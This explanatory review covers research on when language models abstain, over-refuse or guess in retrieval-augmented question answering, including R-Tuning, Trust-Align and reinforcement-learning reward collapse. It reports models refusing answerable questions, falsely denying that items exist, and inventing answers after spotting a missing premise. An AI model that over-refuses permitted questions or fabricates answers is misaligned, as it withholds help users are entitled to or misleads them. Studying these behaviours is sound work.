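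The researchers used this check to sort questions from three datasets, then tested models from 2024 on them. When the context was insufficient, the models often gave wrong answers instead of abstaining, but the stronger ones still answered 35% to 62% of these questions correctly. They drew some answers from memory, guessed the answers to some yes-or-no questions, and sometimes combined part of an answer from a passage with information from memory. A system that abstained whenever the documents were insufficient would lose all of these correct answers.

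Joren and colleagues therefore combined the sufficiency label with the model's stated or estimated confidence, and withheld answers that scored badly on the combination. At most levels of coverage, this gave more accurate answers than confidence alone, with gains of up to about 10%. But the label gave no improvement over confidence alone for Gemma 2 27B on a set of multi-step questions, where the model was right only 18.4% of the time.

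*Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (Chen, Hua and Xiao, 2026) tested whether models can notice a missing fact when told to look for it. One example asks when the director of the film *Parasite* was born. Answering requires one passage that names Bong Joon-ho as the director and another that gives his birth year, 1969. Replacing the second passage with one about the film's awards keeps the documents on topic but removes the answer.

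Researchers gave 12 open models, with 135 million to 32 billion parameters, 300 questions with sufficient documents and 300 with insufficient ones, and told the models to reply "unanswerable" if the documents lacked the answer. Depending on the model, they answered 40.0% to 99.3% of the insufficient cases and refused up to 29.7% of the sufficient ones. Models that did better on one kind of case often did worse on the other. For example, Qwen3-14B answered 40.7% of the insufficient cases and refused 27.0% of the sufficient ones, while Qwen3-32B answered 48.7% and refused 11.7%.

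Tests that use unrelated documents can miss this weakness. On one standard dataset, Chen and colleagues could separate answerable questions from unrelated ones almost perfectly just by counting how many of each question's words appeared in the passage (a score of 0.993, where 0.5 is chance). The same method scored 0.573 when people had written the unanswerable questions to fit the passage.

Confidence in the answer was no better a guide when the questions were about invented news events, which no model could have memorised. Four methods that examined the model's generated answer scored between 0.503 and 0.520 at telling sufficient from insufficient documents. Chen and colleagues' separate scorer, which reads only the question and the documents, scored 0.773. It averaged 0.837 across six datasets, compared with 0.784 for GPT-6 Luna when asked directly whether the documents were sufficient.

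Even a good separate check prevents some answers to sufficient cases. When the researchers put their scorer in front of the 12 models, the share of insufficient cases answered fell from 63.6% to 51.1%, but the share of sufficient cases answered also fell, from 86.1% to 78.3%.

*CLADE* (2026) finds that even an accurate passage can lead a model to guess if it points toward the answer but is too coarse to settle the question. For the railway station, that could be a page stating that the railway reached the district in the 1880s. The paper also cites a finding by Setiawan (2026) that telling a model to abstain fails when passages are misleading, but not when they are missing.

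This tendency to answer is common. In the paired test by Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 35 of the 39 models answered when the evidence was insufficient substantially more often than they abstained when it was sufficient. Gemma 4 31B correctly answered 76.5% of the questions with sufficient context and abstained on 77.0% with insufficient context. It did both for the same question only 57.6% of the time, so either rate alone overstates how well it adjusts to the evidence.

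### Questions that neither source can answer

A test that lets models use memory needs questions that neither their memory nor their documents can answer. Thakur and colleagues based theirs on Minecraft, because its developers keep adding items and creatures. Models could search the 2,642 pages of the game's wiki that existed by 31 March 2025. The 300 unanswerable questions came from 170 pages created after that date, and another 700 answerable questions were written in the same way from the older pages.

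A language model wrote each question to follow a short scenario, such as riding a horse across the plains. A different model checked that the older pages answered the answerable questions and didn't answer the others. The researchers also reviewed all the unanswerable questions and replaced 21 malformed ones.

Some of the tested models had no published training cutoff, so they might have seen the newer pages. To check, the researchers had the models answer the questions without the documents. GPT-OSS 120B did best on the unanswerable questions, at 19.8% accuracy, although its training cutoff is June 2024, before any of the pages existed. It presumably guessed its correct answers from how similar items work. No other model did better, so there was no sign that any had learned the new pages.

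One question asks how many armour points copper horse armour provides. The answer is 4, but the wiki had no page on it until July 2025. The search returns pages on leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armour, which are closely related and don't help. Three models replied in different ways:

- **Gemma 4 31B** replied that the context didn't contain the answer and that it would need to know whether the item existed.
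- **Llama 3.3 70B**, answering without documents, gave 8 points.
- **Qwen3 32B**, with thinking enabled, replied that copper horse armour was "not a recognized item in the game" and would give 0 points, then offered the figure for golden horse armour.

Only Gemma's reply counts as a correct abstention. Qwen's is a premise denial, an unsupported claim that the thing the user asked about doesn't exist. The only basis for the claim was the item's absence from the model's learned knowledge and the retrieved documents. By contrast, the chatbots that corrected NPR's question about the monastery were right to reject the premise, because there was evidence that Russia had shelled it.

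Thakur and colleagues count a premise denial as a failure even if the item didn't exist when the documents were written. The reply "I can't find copper horse armour in these pages" would be as useful as a denial to a player who had misremembered an item's name, and it wouldn't mislead a player who already had the armour. This supports the scoring rule, though it may seem harsh because the prompt didn't warn models that the game might have newer items.

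### What retrieval changes

The study covered 27 models. Thirteen can run with or without thinking (writing out reasoning before answering), which makes 40 configurations. Each configuration answered every question without retrieval, with one search that returned five passages, and with repeated retrieval, in which the model could trigger up to two more rounds if it judged the passages insufficient. Answer accuracy gives half a mark for a partly correct answer and none for an abstention.

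| Average over 40 configurations | No retrieval | One retrieval | Repeated retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unanswerable questions** | | | |
| Correct abstention | 17.1% | 56.4% | 46.4% |
| Premise denial | 32.4% | 13.8% | 17.5% |
| Attempted answer | 50.5% | 29.8% | 36.1% |
| **Answerable questions** | | | |
| Attempted | 90.6% | 97.3% | 97.9% |
| Answer accuracy | 24.3% | 68.5% | 69.3% |

A single retrieval improved both refusal quality and answer quality. Correct abstention rose significantly in 38 of the 40 configurations and fell significantly in none. Better information can therefore ease the trade-off, at least up to a point. Repeated retrieval added less than one point of accuracy and lowered correct abstention by ten points. Correct abstention fell significantly in 30 configurations and rose significantly in none.

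Joren and colleagues, by contrast, found that models abstained less with documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84.1% to 52%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 18.6%. Much of that fall was desirable, because all of their questions had answers and the documents often supplied them. In the Minecraft test, too, models with documents declined fewer of the answerable questions. The rise in abstention in that test came from questions that the documents couldn't answer, which Joren and colleagues didn't separate in those figures.

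GPT-OSS 120B's answers about the Sulfur Cube, a creature added after the cut-off, show how further searching can lead to a wrong answer. The model was asked for the creature's distinct archetypes, of which there are twelve. Without documents, it invented three. After one search, it correctly abstained. After more searching, it found a page about the Magma Cube, an older creature, treated the two as the same, and listed the Magma Cube's three sizes.

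The extra text may contribute to the problem, along with the extra rounds of searching. For 11 models, raising the number of passages from five to ten in a single search reduced correct abstention from 56.8% to 51.7%, while repeated retrieval reduced it to 44.9%. The drop in correct abstention varies widely between models. Going from one passage to ten raised Qwen3.5 27B's accuracy from 58.5% to 79.9% but cut its correct abstention from 43.7% to 26.3%. Gemma 4 31B gained almost as much accuracy, from 53.0% to 72.3%, and its correct abstention fell only from 82.7% to 79.7%.

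Rewriting the query and re-ranking the results didn't help models abstain either. Correct abstention fell for all 12 models tested, from 54.7% to 49.8% on average, though few of the individual differences were statistically significant. Removing the scenarios from the questions raised correct abstention from 50.9% to 57.4%, probably because the scenarios had been causing the search to retrieve passages about familiar parts of the game.

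### Model size, release date and thinking

Larger models answered more accurately but weren't reliably better at abstaining. Among the 20 open models, with one retrieval, total parameters had a rank correlation of 0.60 with answer accuracy and −0.24 with correct abstention, though the latter was not statistically significant. Across all 27 models, correct abstention was not significantly associated with release date either.

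Newer model families such as Qwen3.5 often decline to answer by denying that the item in question exists. The result for release date depends on whether these premise denials count as abstentions. If they do, newer models do better, with a correlation of 0.47. With one retrieval, Qwen3.5 models correctly abstained on 35.1% of the unanswerable questions and Cohere's Command A on 69.7%. Counting premise denials would raise these rates to 73.9% and 72.0% and hide the difference between the models.

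Thinking had a similar effect on how models declined. Without retrieval, enabling it lowered correct abstention by an average of 14 points. The drop was significant for 8 of the 13 models, and no model had a significant rise. Thakur and colleagues compared the same questions with thinking off and on, and found that 372 abstentions became premise denials while only 51 changed the other way. If both count as declining, thinking raised the rate of declining by an average of 1.9 points. So without documents, thinking mostly changed the reason models gave for not answering, from saying they didn't know to claiming the item didn't exist.

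Developers can't assume that longer reasoning will make a model better at abstaining. With one retrieval, thinking barely changed correct abstention on average, because it rose by 11.6 points for the six Qwen3 models and fell by 11.6 for the other seven. Results were also mixed in the documents-only test by Zhang, Peng and colleagues. With thinking, Qwen3.6-27B answered in 56.6% of cases where the context was insufficient, up from 27.9%, while Qwen3.5-9B answered in 17.3%, down from 32.1%.

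### Models trained to abstain

Thakur and colleagues also tested three models that other researchers had trained to abstain. Two were trained with Trust-Align, which teaches a model to answer only from retrieved documents and to abstain otherwise. Trust-Align was published with a measure called Trust-Score. The third model, Abstain-R1, was trained through reinforcement learning to reply "I don't know" and state what information is missing. Each model had one retrieval. The attempt rates marked "about" below are calculated from the published accuracy figures.

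| Model | Correct abstention | Answerable questions attempted | Answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (original) | 57.0% | about 96% | 57.9% |
| Trust-Align 7B | 89.7% | 42.7% | 24.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B (original) | 35.7% | about 98% | 49.1% |
| Trust-Align 3B | 89.3% | 43.6% | 22.7% |
| Abstain-R1 3B | 87.7% | 73.1% | 44.9% |

Training made all three models much better at declining unanswerable questions, but they also declined many questions they should have answered. Trust-Align 7B lost more than half of the original model's accuracy. Most of this loss came from withheld answers, since its accuracy on the questions it attempted was 57.4%, close to the original model's 60.5%.

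However, those two figures cover different sets of questions. Trust-Align 7B abstained on 401 answerable questions, on which the original model scored 52.4%. The published totals imply that the original scored about 65% on the remaining 299, compared with Trust-Align's 57.4%. So about 30 of the 33 points of lost accuracy came from withheld answers, and about three came from worse answers to questions the model still attempted. The pattern is clearer in the 3B version. It scored 52.2% on the questions it attempted, while the original scored about 57% on those same questions, even though the original's accuracy across all the questions it attempted was only 50.3%.

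Abstain-R1 lost less accuracy, though its results came partly from its special prompt. With that prompt and no extra training, the original 3B model reached 75.7% correct abstention while attempting 75.9% of the answerable questions. Some models without this specialised training did as well or better. Gemini 2.5 Flash, with thinking disabled, matched Abstain-R1's 87.7% correct abstention and attempted 78.7% of the answerable questions. Gemma 4 31B abstained correctly 83.3% of the time while attempting 95.7%. These results show that a model can abstain correctly at a high rate without so many over-refusals. They don't show what better training could have achieved with the small Qwen models, because they come from different models.

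Trust-Align was at a slight disadvantage in this test because it had learned to abstain whenever the documents didn't contain the answer, while the benchmark also accepts answers from memory. Some of its over-refusals were therefore correct under the rule it had learned. But the search returned the passage each question was based on for 91% of the answerable questions, and Trust-Align 7B declined 57% of them, so most of its over-refusals were probably on questions whose answers were in the retrieved documents.

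## How training a model to refuse can make its answers worse

Training a model on examples that end in "I don't know" can also change its replies to questions it used to answer correctly. Trust-Align's over-refusals are a severe case of this side effect, which other kinds of refusal training share.

### R-Tuning

Hanning Zhang, Shizhe Diao and colleagues introduced R-Tuning in 2024, and later studies often use it as a baseline. It is supervised fine-tuning with targets that depend on what the model already gets right:

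1. The model answers every question in a training set that comes with correct answers.
2. The developers check the replies and sort the questions into those the model got right and those it got wrong.
3. They write a target reply for each question. The target is the correct answer if the model got the question right, and it expresses uncertainty if the model got it wrong.
4. They fine-tune the model on these questions and targets.

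Suppose the model correctly names Lisbon as the capital of Portugal but invents a meaning for PGGB. Developers then train it to keep answering "Lisbon" but to say "I don't know" when asked about PGGB. They hope it will also decline new questions of the kind it tends to get wrong.

In step 3, Zhou and colleagues replace the answer with a refusal, as in the example. Zhang and colleagues, who proposed TAPS, instead keep the correct answer in every target and add "I am sure" or "I am unsure" after it. Their target for PGGB would be the guild's name followed by "I am unsure". They count an unsure reply as an abstention.

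Zhang and colleagues compared R-Tuned models with untuned models, using a semantic-entropy threshold to make the untuned models answer the same share of questions. Averaged over nine combinations of model and dataset, 28.98% of the R-Tuned models' answers were wrong, compared with 23.61% of the untuned models' answers. The R-Tuned models had the higher error rate in all nine combinations, and the widest gap was 42.9% against 32.1%, for Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions. These figures don't show how much of the difference came from worse answers and how much from a worse choice of which answers to withhold.

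### Opposite targets and stale labels

*Utilize the Flow Before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) identifies two conflicts in this kind of training data that lead to over-refusal.

Refusal training can make answers worse by giving similar questions opposite targets. Suppose a training set contains ten questions about when railway stations in neighbouring Portuguese towns opened, and the model gets four right and six wrong. Four examples then train it to give a year, and six train it to reply "I don't know", although the questions differ only in the name of the town. If nothing in the model's hidden state separates the four from the six, the model fits the examples best by refusing each question with probability 0.6. A system that always picks the most likely reply will then refuse all ten, including the four it could have answered. Real hidden states carry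 some information about whether a model knows an answer, so the conflict is rarely this complete.

The other conflict is that the labels become outdated. Developers assign them once, from the starting model's answers, but fine-tuning changes which questions the model can answer. A model that got PGGB wrong at the start might learn the guild's name from another training example. The target for PGGB would still be "I don't know", so further training would teach the model to refuse a question it could now answer. The version of R-Tuning that Zhang and colleagues tested goes through its training data four times with the same labels, which gives this plenty of opportunity to happen.

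### How reinforcement learning can end in silence

Reinforcement learning avoids stale labels because it scores the model's current replies, but it can still make a model refuse far too often.

Che and colleagues analyse a reward of +1 for a correct answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention. If the model has a probability q of being right, answering earns on average:

m = q − λ(1 − q)

Answering has a positive expected score only when q, the probability of being right, is greater than λ/(1 + λ), where λ is the penalty for a wrong answer. With a penalty of 1, the model should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right. With a penalty of 4.5, it should answer only above about 82%. A model that followed this rule exactly would abstain well, but training adjusts a model in small steps and may not produce one that follows it.

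In a simple example, a model earns 1 for a correct answer, loses 1 for a wrong one, and gets 0 for declining. It gets an easy question right 60% of the time and a hard one right 20% of the time, so answering the easy question earns 0.2 on average and answering the hard one loses 0.6. The best policy is to answer only the easy question. But if training can only raise or lower the chance of answering both questions together, it lowers that chance, because answering both loses an average of 0.2 per question. The average reward rises from −0.2 towards zero, even though the model gives up a question worth answering.

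Che and colleagues prove that in their setting the collapse depends on this kind of sharing. If each question had its own adjustable chance of being answered, the model would end up close to the right rule. The problem resembles the conflict over similar questions in R-Tuning, since in both cases what the model learns from questions it should decline also affects how it responds to questions it should answer.

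The penalty for moving away from the original model does little to stop this drift, because its effect fades along with the reward's. If p is the model's chance of answering, the gradients of the penalty and the reward are both multiplied by p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time. The penalty's gradient also includes a factor that grows as the model moves further from its original behaviour, but it grows too slowly to offset the fall in p(1 − p).

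A common way of comparing replies within a group creates another problem. It subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose the penalty for a wrong answer is 4.5, a correct answer gets 1 and an abstention gets 0. The model produces five replies to a question, four of which abstain. If the fifth is wrong, the average reward is −0.9 and the standard deviation is 1.8, so the wrong answer scores (−4.5 + 0.9)/1.8 = −2. If the fifth is correct, the average is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so the correct answer scores (1 − 0.2)/0.4 = +2. The two scores are equal in size, as they would be if the penalty were 1. Once answers are rare, training therefore pushes the model to answer whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right, however high the developer sets the penalty.

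In experiments, within ten training steps, the reward stopped real language models from answering questions they could demonstrably still solve. Che and colleagues reproduced the collapse in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. In a single run with a 7-billion-parameter model, they also saw the late recovery that their theory predicts. The experiments matter because the proof covers only simplified models, not ordinary language models, which use the same weights to answer and to refuse.

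Collapse isn't always so complete. Zhang and colleagues say that models trained this way have answer rates in a "narrow, conservative range". "Narrow" describes their own TruthRL models better than "conservative" does, because the Llama versions still answered about 90% of TriviaQA questions.

As a fix, Che and colleagues propose not rewarding abstention. During training, the model answers every question and states its confidence. Training rewards correct answers and scores the confidence with the Brier rule. Because the model always answers during training, its chance of answering can't shrink to zero. The system abstains only in use, by withholding answers whose confidence falls below a threshold. In their experiments, this improved coverage, accuracy and calibration.

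### Irrelevant documents before any refusal training

R-Tuning's labels are based on what a model can recall from memory, but a system that retrieves documents should also answer questions that its documents answer. Zhou and colleagues tested how refusal training affects models in such systems. They used Llama-3.1-8B for English questions and Qwen-2.5-7B for Chinese questions, because each model had more knowledge in that language. The questions have short factual answers and mostly need only one document.

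Their experiments use Natural Questions, RGB, and a Chinese collection called CRUD. Chen, Lin and colleagues built RGB from news articles for *Benchmarking Large Language Models in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. It has 600 basic questions, half of them in Chinese, which gives 300 for Qwen. Useful documents contain the answer to the question. Irrelevant documents don't, but they are still on topic because a search system picked them for their similarity to the question. For a question about when the 2022 Winter Olympics end, one irrelevant document reports on the Games' new one-person bobsleigh event.

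Before any refusal training, the researchers measured calibration with no documents, with ten irrelevant ones, and with one useful document among nine irrelevant ones. The table shows Brier scores, where lower is better.

| | No documents | Ten irrelevant | One useful, nine irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, agreement among samples | 0.127 | 0.192 | 0.026 |
| Llama, top-two gap | 0.104 | 0.162 | 0.041 |
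| Llama, stated confidence, asked once | 0.445 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Qwen, agreement among samples | 0.250 | 0.261 | 0.078 |
| Qwen, top-two gap | 0.201 | 0.182 | 0.083 |
| Qwen, stated confidence, asked once | 0.477 | 0.441 | 0.119 |

Giving the models a useful document improved every score compared with no documents. It also improved every score except Llama's stated confidence compared with ten irrelevant documents. Adding ten irrelevant documents to the useful one changed the agreement scores by only 0.028 for Llama and 0.075 for Qwen, so these scores depended mainly on whether the documents contained the answer.

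Zhou and colleagues also conclude that calibration gets worse when all the documents are irrelevant, but their results are mixed. Calibration got worse for Llama's sampled answers, barely changed for Qwen's agreement score, improved for Qwen's top-two gap, and improved a great deal for Llama's stated confidence. These scores exclude refusals, and the models refused many more questions when the documents were irrelevant, so the comparison is uneven. The damage is clearer on the questions the models knew best, where their confidence went from slightly too low without documents to much too high with irrelevant ones.

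The effect on Qwen's replies was far larger. The counts below are again the published rates multiplied by 300. Without documents, Qwen correctly answered 119 of the 152 questions labelled as known to it and refused none. With ten irrelevant documents, it correctly answered 22 and refused 54, and its wrong answers rose by 43. So over-refusal accounts for only a little more than half of the 97 correct answers lost.

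### Five ways of training the same model

Zhou and colleagues then trained five versions of Qwen on the same questions, with different documents and targets:

- **R-Tuning** uses no documents. The target is the correct answer if the model knows it and "I don't know" otherwise.
- **Irrelevant-only tuning** adds irrelevant documents to each question but sets the target in the same way, according to what the model remembers.
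- **Useful-only tuning** adds useful documents, and the target is always the correct answer.
- **Mixed tuning** puts useful and irrelevant documents in the same prompt, again with the correct answer as the target.
- **Combined tuning** uses the training examples of both irrelevant-only and mixed tuning.

The last four are versions of in-context fine-tuning, which trains a model with documents in the prompt. Only R-Tuning, irrelevant-only tuning and combined tuning include refusals. The counts below, again calculated from the published rates, show how each version responded when all ten documents were irrelevant.

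| Ten irrelevant documents | Correct | Wrong | Proper refusals | Over-refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 32 | 159 | 55 | 54 |
| R-Tuning | 25 | 60 | 112 | 103 |
| Irrelevant-only | 100 | 73 | 86 | 41 |
| Useful-only | 120 | 180 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | 129 | 171 | 0 | 0 |
| Combined | 123 | 159 | 15 | 3 |

R-Tuning raised refusal F1 from 0.341 to 0.579 and overall accuracy from 0.290 to 0.457, but it also nearly doubled over-refusals, to 103 of the 152 known questions. Zhou and colleagues conclude that R-Tuning makes over-refusal worse, and by their definition this is correct.

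A user might still prefer the R-Tuned model here. On the known questions, correct answers fell only from 22 to 21, while wrong answers fell from 76 to 28, so nearly all of the extra over-refusals replaced wrong answers. Across all 300 questions, R-Tuning removed 99 wrong answers and seven correct ones. But it did not help the model ignore the documents and use its memory, which would have produced many more correct answers.

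Irrelevant-only tuning tripled the number of correct answers, cut wrong answers by more than half, and reduced over-refusals.

Better refusals didn't always come with better calibration either. Under a Brier score that also covers refusals, R-Tuning worsened calibration with irrelevant documents from 0.325 to 0.408. Mixed tuning had the best score, 0.189, although that model never refused. Its confidence would still have been more useful to a system that withheld the model's least certain answers.

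### When one document contains the answer

The results change when one of the ten documents contains the answer.

| One useful document, nine irrelevant | Correct | Wrong | Proper refusals | Over-refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 259 | 41 | 0 | 0 |
| R-Tuning | 238 | 41 | 11 | 10 |
| Irrelevant-only | 193 | 38 | 43 | 26 |
| Useful-only | 248 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | 246 | 54 | 0 | 0 |
| Combined | 248 | 52 | 0 | 0 |

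The untuned model was the best of the six at answering. By refusing, R-Tuning lost 21 correct answers without reducing the number of wrong ones. Irrelevant-only tuning, which had done very well with irrelevant documents, lost 66 correct answers and removed only three wrong ones. Yet its refusal F1 of 0.573 was the highest in this setting, compared with 0.301 for R-Tuning and zero for the untuned model.

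The score is high because the labels are based only on the model's memory, not on the document. All 43 of the "proper" refusals were on questions whose answers were in the prompt. Of the 148 questions labelled as unknown, the untuned model answered 109 correctly and 39 wrongly, while the irrelevant-only version answered 72 correctly and 33 wrongly. On balance, 37 of the 43 proper refusals replaced correct answers.

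Under the same labels, those 43 refusals count as successes, so the published overall accuracy falls only from 86.3% to 78.7%. If every question with a useful document calls for an answer, accuracy falls to 64.3%, a drop almost three times as large.

Zhou and colleagues interpret the score in opposite ways in the two versions of their paper. In the published version, they write that irrelevant-only tuning appears to have the best refusal quality here, but advise caution because of the labels. In the extended version, they write that it "actually performs the worst", which is right in terms of what matters to a user.

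The model probably failed because the data for irrelevant-only tuning contained no documents with an answer in them. The right reply in every example depended only on the model's memory, so the model learned to disregard documents. This made it robust to irrelevant documents, but it also led the model to refuse questions when a document contained the answer.

Zhou and colleagues measure this with a context-use rate. For most of the models, the published rate matches the share of questions labelled unknown that the model answered correctly when given a useful document.

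| Context-use rate | Ten useful documents | One useful, nine irrelevant |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.759 | 0.738 |
| R-Tuning | 0.750 | 0.682 |
| Irrelevant-only | 0.750 | 0.591 |
| Useful-only | 0.824 | 0.723 |
| Mixed | 0.777 | 0.696 |
| Combined | 0.770 | 0.703 |

When only one of the ten documents was useful, all five refusal-tuned models scored lower than the untuned model. When all ten were useful, useful-only, mixed and combined tuning beat the untuned model, and R-Tuning and irrelevant-only tuning trailed it by only 0.009, or about one question in 148. The paper's claim that all the tuned models used context less well therefore doesn't hold with ten useful documents. The tuned models could still read an answer when every document contained it, but had more trouble picking out one useful document from ten. With one useful document, irrelevant-only tuning may have scored even lower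 than the table shows, because the counts imply a rate of 0.486 instead of 0.591.

Some of R-Tuning's loss of 21 correct answers may come from fine-tuning in general rather than from training on refusals. Useful-only tuning contained no refusals, and it still lost 11 correct answers when there was one useful document.

### What R-Tuning did to the model's memory

A model given no documents has nothing to distract it, so its answers show what it recalls from memory. R-Tuning also trains models without documents, so it should do well in this setting.

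| No documents | Correct | Wrong | Proper refusals | Over-refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 120 | 172 | 8 | 0 |
| R-Tuning | 96 | 147 | 41 | 16 |
| Irrelevant-only | 121 | 148 | 25 | 6 |
| Useful-only | 133 | 167 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | 132 | 168 | 0 | 0 |
| Combined | 122 | 173 | 5 | 0 |

After R-Tuning, the model gave 243 answers instead of 292, but the share that were wrong rose slightly, from 58.9% to 60.5%. Refusing more questions should lower that share if the model chooses which to refuse even a little better than at random. The model did choose better than at random, since 41 of its 57 refusals were on questions labelled as unknown, so its answers to the questions it still attempted must have got worse.

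On the questions it still answered, the model trained with R-Tuning got at least seven fewer right than the untuned model had. Correct answers fell by 24 in total. Refusals can account for at most 17 of those, because only 16 refusals were over-refusals and the untuned model had correctly answered only one question labelled as unknown. A difference of seven questions out of 243 could be chance, so these totals alone are weak evidence that R-Tuning damaged the model's knowledge.

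The loss looks larger on the 152 known questions, where correct answers fell from 119 to 85 as the model refused 16 questions and gave 18 more wrong answers. But the labels favour the untuned model, because its own success determined which questions were labelled as known. Almost any change to the model would lower its score on these questions and raise its score on the rest. Irrelevant-only tuning, for example, lost 11 correct answers on the known questions and gained 12 on the unknown ones, so its total barely changed. R-Tuning gained only 10 on the unknown questions, too few to make up for the 34 it lost on the known ones.

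The paper also gives a denoising rate. When the model has no documents, this rate measures how accurately it answers questions it knows. R-Tuning lowered the rate from 0.579 to 0.444. Calculating the rate from the counts gives a larger drop, from 0.783 to 0.559, and the published figures don't explain the difference. Zhou and colleagues conclude that R-Tuning seems to trade some of the model's underlying knowledge for a greater ability to express refusals.

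The refusal targets seem the most likely cause of the drop in correct answers from memory, though a test of one model on 300 questions can't establish this. Useful-only and mixed tuning used the same training questions without any refusals, and both raised the number of correct answers from memory. This makes it less likely that fine-tuning in general caused the drop.

The discrepancy between the two sets of figures matters more for in-context fine-tuning. All four versions improved the model's recall of known facts according to the published denoising rates, from 0.579 to at least 0.704, but according to the counts, all four were below the untuned model's 0.783. With irrelevant documents, all four were far better than the untuned model on both sets of figures. Mixed tuning reached a denoising rate of 0.691, compared with 0.191 for the untuned model and 0.138 for R-Tuning.

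### Whether the conflict is necessary

The extended version of the paper says that "the refusal ability may conflict with the quality of the answer". The published version makes the milder claim that better refusals don't necessarily bring better calibration or accuracy. The results support the milder claim, since they show that a model can get better at refusing without getting worse at answering. With irrelevant documents, irrelevant-only tuning raised refusal F1 from 0.341 to 0.601 and tripled the number of correct answers. Without documents, it raised refusal F1 from 0.085 to 0.245 and left the number of correct answers unchanged.

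None of the five versions managed this in every setting. Combined tuning taught the model both to refuse when neither source had the answer and to use a document that did. The model then answered well in all three settings but almost stopped refusing, with 5 refusals without documents, 18 with irrelevant ones and none with a useful one. Conflicting training targets may be the cause. For a question the model doesn't know, the target is "I don't know" in one prompt and the correct answer in another, and both prompts contain passages on the same subject. Most of the training examples probably ended in an answer, so if the model couldn't reliably tell the prompts apart, answering would have matched the target more often.

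Changing a small share of the training data can be enough to make a model abstain more often. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) rewrote 2.5% of the training replies as abstentions and fine-tuned four open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They chose the replies with influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affects a given behaviour. The models then abstained more on unanswerable questions, and this worked better than rewriting randomly chosen replies. Giving the same examples more weight, or deleting them, had no consistent effect.

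Luo and colleagues report no loss of general capability, which suggests that a small, well-chosen change can avoid much of the damage. But their questions, such as how long it will be before AI takes over the world, had no known answer. Such questions often look different from ordinary ones. R-Tuning has the harder task of separating ordinary questions that the model can answer correctly from those it can't. Luo and colleagues' main measure was the share of unanswerable questions that a model declined, which doesn't count over-refusals.

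TruthRL is another case in which answers improved when a model was trained to abstain, probably because the reward also favours correct answers. Whether training to abstain makes answers worse seems to depend on what the training data covers. Answer quality fell most when training left out a situation that the model later faced, or gave opposite targets to questions that the model couldn't tell apart.

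### Checking memory before refusing

If training can't reliably teach one model to handle every setting, a system can make part of the decision whether to answer outside the model. The simplest way is to withhold any answer with low confidence. But irrelevant documents lower the model's confidence even on facts it knows. Zhou and colleagues found that a simple confidence threshold raised overall accuracy but led to many more over-refusals, with the rate rising from 0.270 to 0.462 for the version with irrelevant-only tuning.

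Their remedy has two stages. The system first measures the model's uncertainty without documents, U₀, and with documents, U₁. A low U₀ suggests that the model knows the answer from memory. The change, U₁ − U₀, indicates whether the documents help or interfere. From U₀ and this change, the system then infers whether the answer is in the model's memory, in the documents or in neither. It applies the refusal threshold only when the answer seems to be in neither, and otherwise answers with or without the documents.

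For the question about the Portuguese railway station, if 14 of 16 samples without documents give 1887, the system can answer from memory and disregard a page about bus timetables. If those samples disagree but 15 of 16 samples with the museum's page in the prompt give 1887, it can answer from the page. If the samples disagree both with and without documents, the system may refuse.

Zhou and colleagues compared this method with a simple threshold, using ten irrelevant documents for each question.

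| | Overall accuracy, simple threshold | Overall accuracy, two stages | Over-refusal rate, simple threshold | Over-refusal rate, two stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.437 | 0.523 | 0.770 | 0.282 |
| Irrelevant-only | 0.673 | 0.729 | 0.462 | 0.176 |
| Useful-only | 0.683 | 0.697 | 0.243 | 0.106 |

The two-stage method was better for all three models. With irrelevant-only tuning, it raised overall accuracy from 0.673 to 0.729 and cut over-refusals by more than half. The share of known questions answered wrongly also fell, from 0.098 to 0.059, so the method didn't reduce over-refusals simply by allowing more wrong answers. The gain in accuracy was much smaller with useful-only tuning, which had less over-refusal to correct.

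The test was easier for the method because all the documents were irrelevant, so falling back on memory never meant ignoring a useful one. These results don't show how often the system would disregard a page that contained the answer, a mistake that was common after irrelevant-only tuning. A false document could also mislead the system. If the museum's page misprinted the year as 1897, the samples might all agree on 1897, and the drop in uncertainty would make the page look helpful.

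Zhou and colleagues chose the thresholds by trying many values on a separate set of questions, and a system whose searches succeed more often might need different ones. The method also has to estimate uncertainty both with and without documents. With 16 samples for each estimate, it needs 32 replies per question.

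## How training a model to answer can make its refusals worse

When training makes a model better at solving harder problems, the model may stop declining problems that have no solution.

Developers often train reasoning models by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The reward is typically 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else, so "I don't know" gets the same reward as a wrong answer (tests that grade only accuracy create a similar incentive). Suppose a model produces eight replies to one problem, of which two are right, five are wrong and one is an abstention. The average reward is 0.25. Relative to that average, the correct replies score +0.75 and become more likely, while the abstention scores −0.25, the same as the wrong answers. If all eight replies fail, they all score 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem. Abstaining therefore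 never gets a higher reward than guessing, even on problems the model can't solve. Every training problem also has an answer, so the model is never trained on one where it should abstain.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, work out when this kind of training favours answering. If the reward is r for a correct answer and b for an abstention, and the model is right with probability p, answering has the higher expected reward when pr > b. The usual reward sets b to 0, so any chance of success is enough. They tested the rule by rewarding a small model for saying "I don't know" on school maths problems, which it got right about 70% of the time when it answered. In the runs where the rule favoured answering, the model never ended up declining nearly everything.

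*AbstentionOPSD* reports that reasoning models often answer flawed problems even after identifying the flaw. One question asks for the cost of a 36-minute payphone call whose rate drops to 20 cents a minute after the sixteenth minute, but omits the earlier rate. Models routinely write that the rate is missing, then assume one and give an exact price. When Qwen3-4B's reasoning explicitly identified a missing premise, the model still invented an answer more than 40% of the time.

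### Abstention before and after reasoning training

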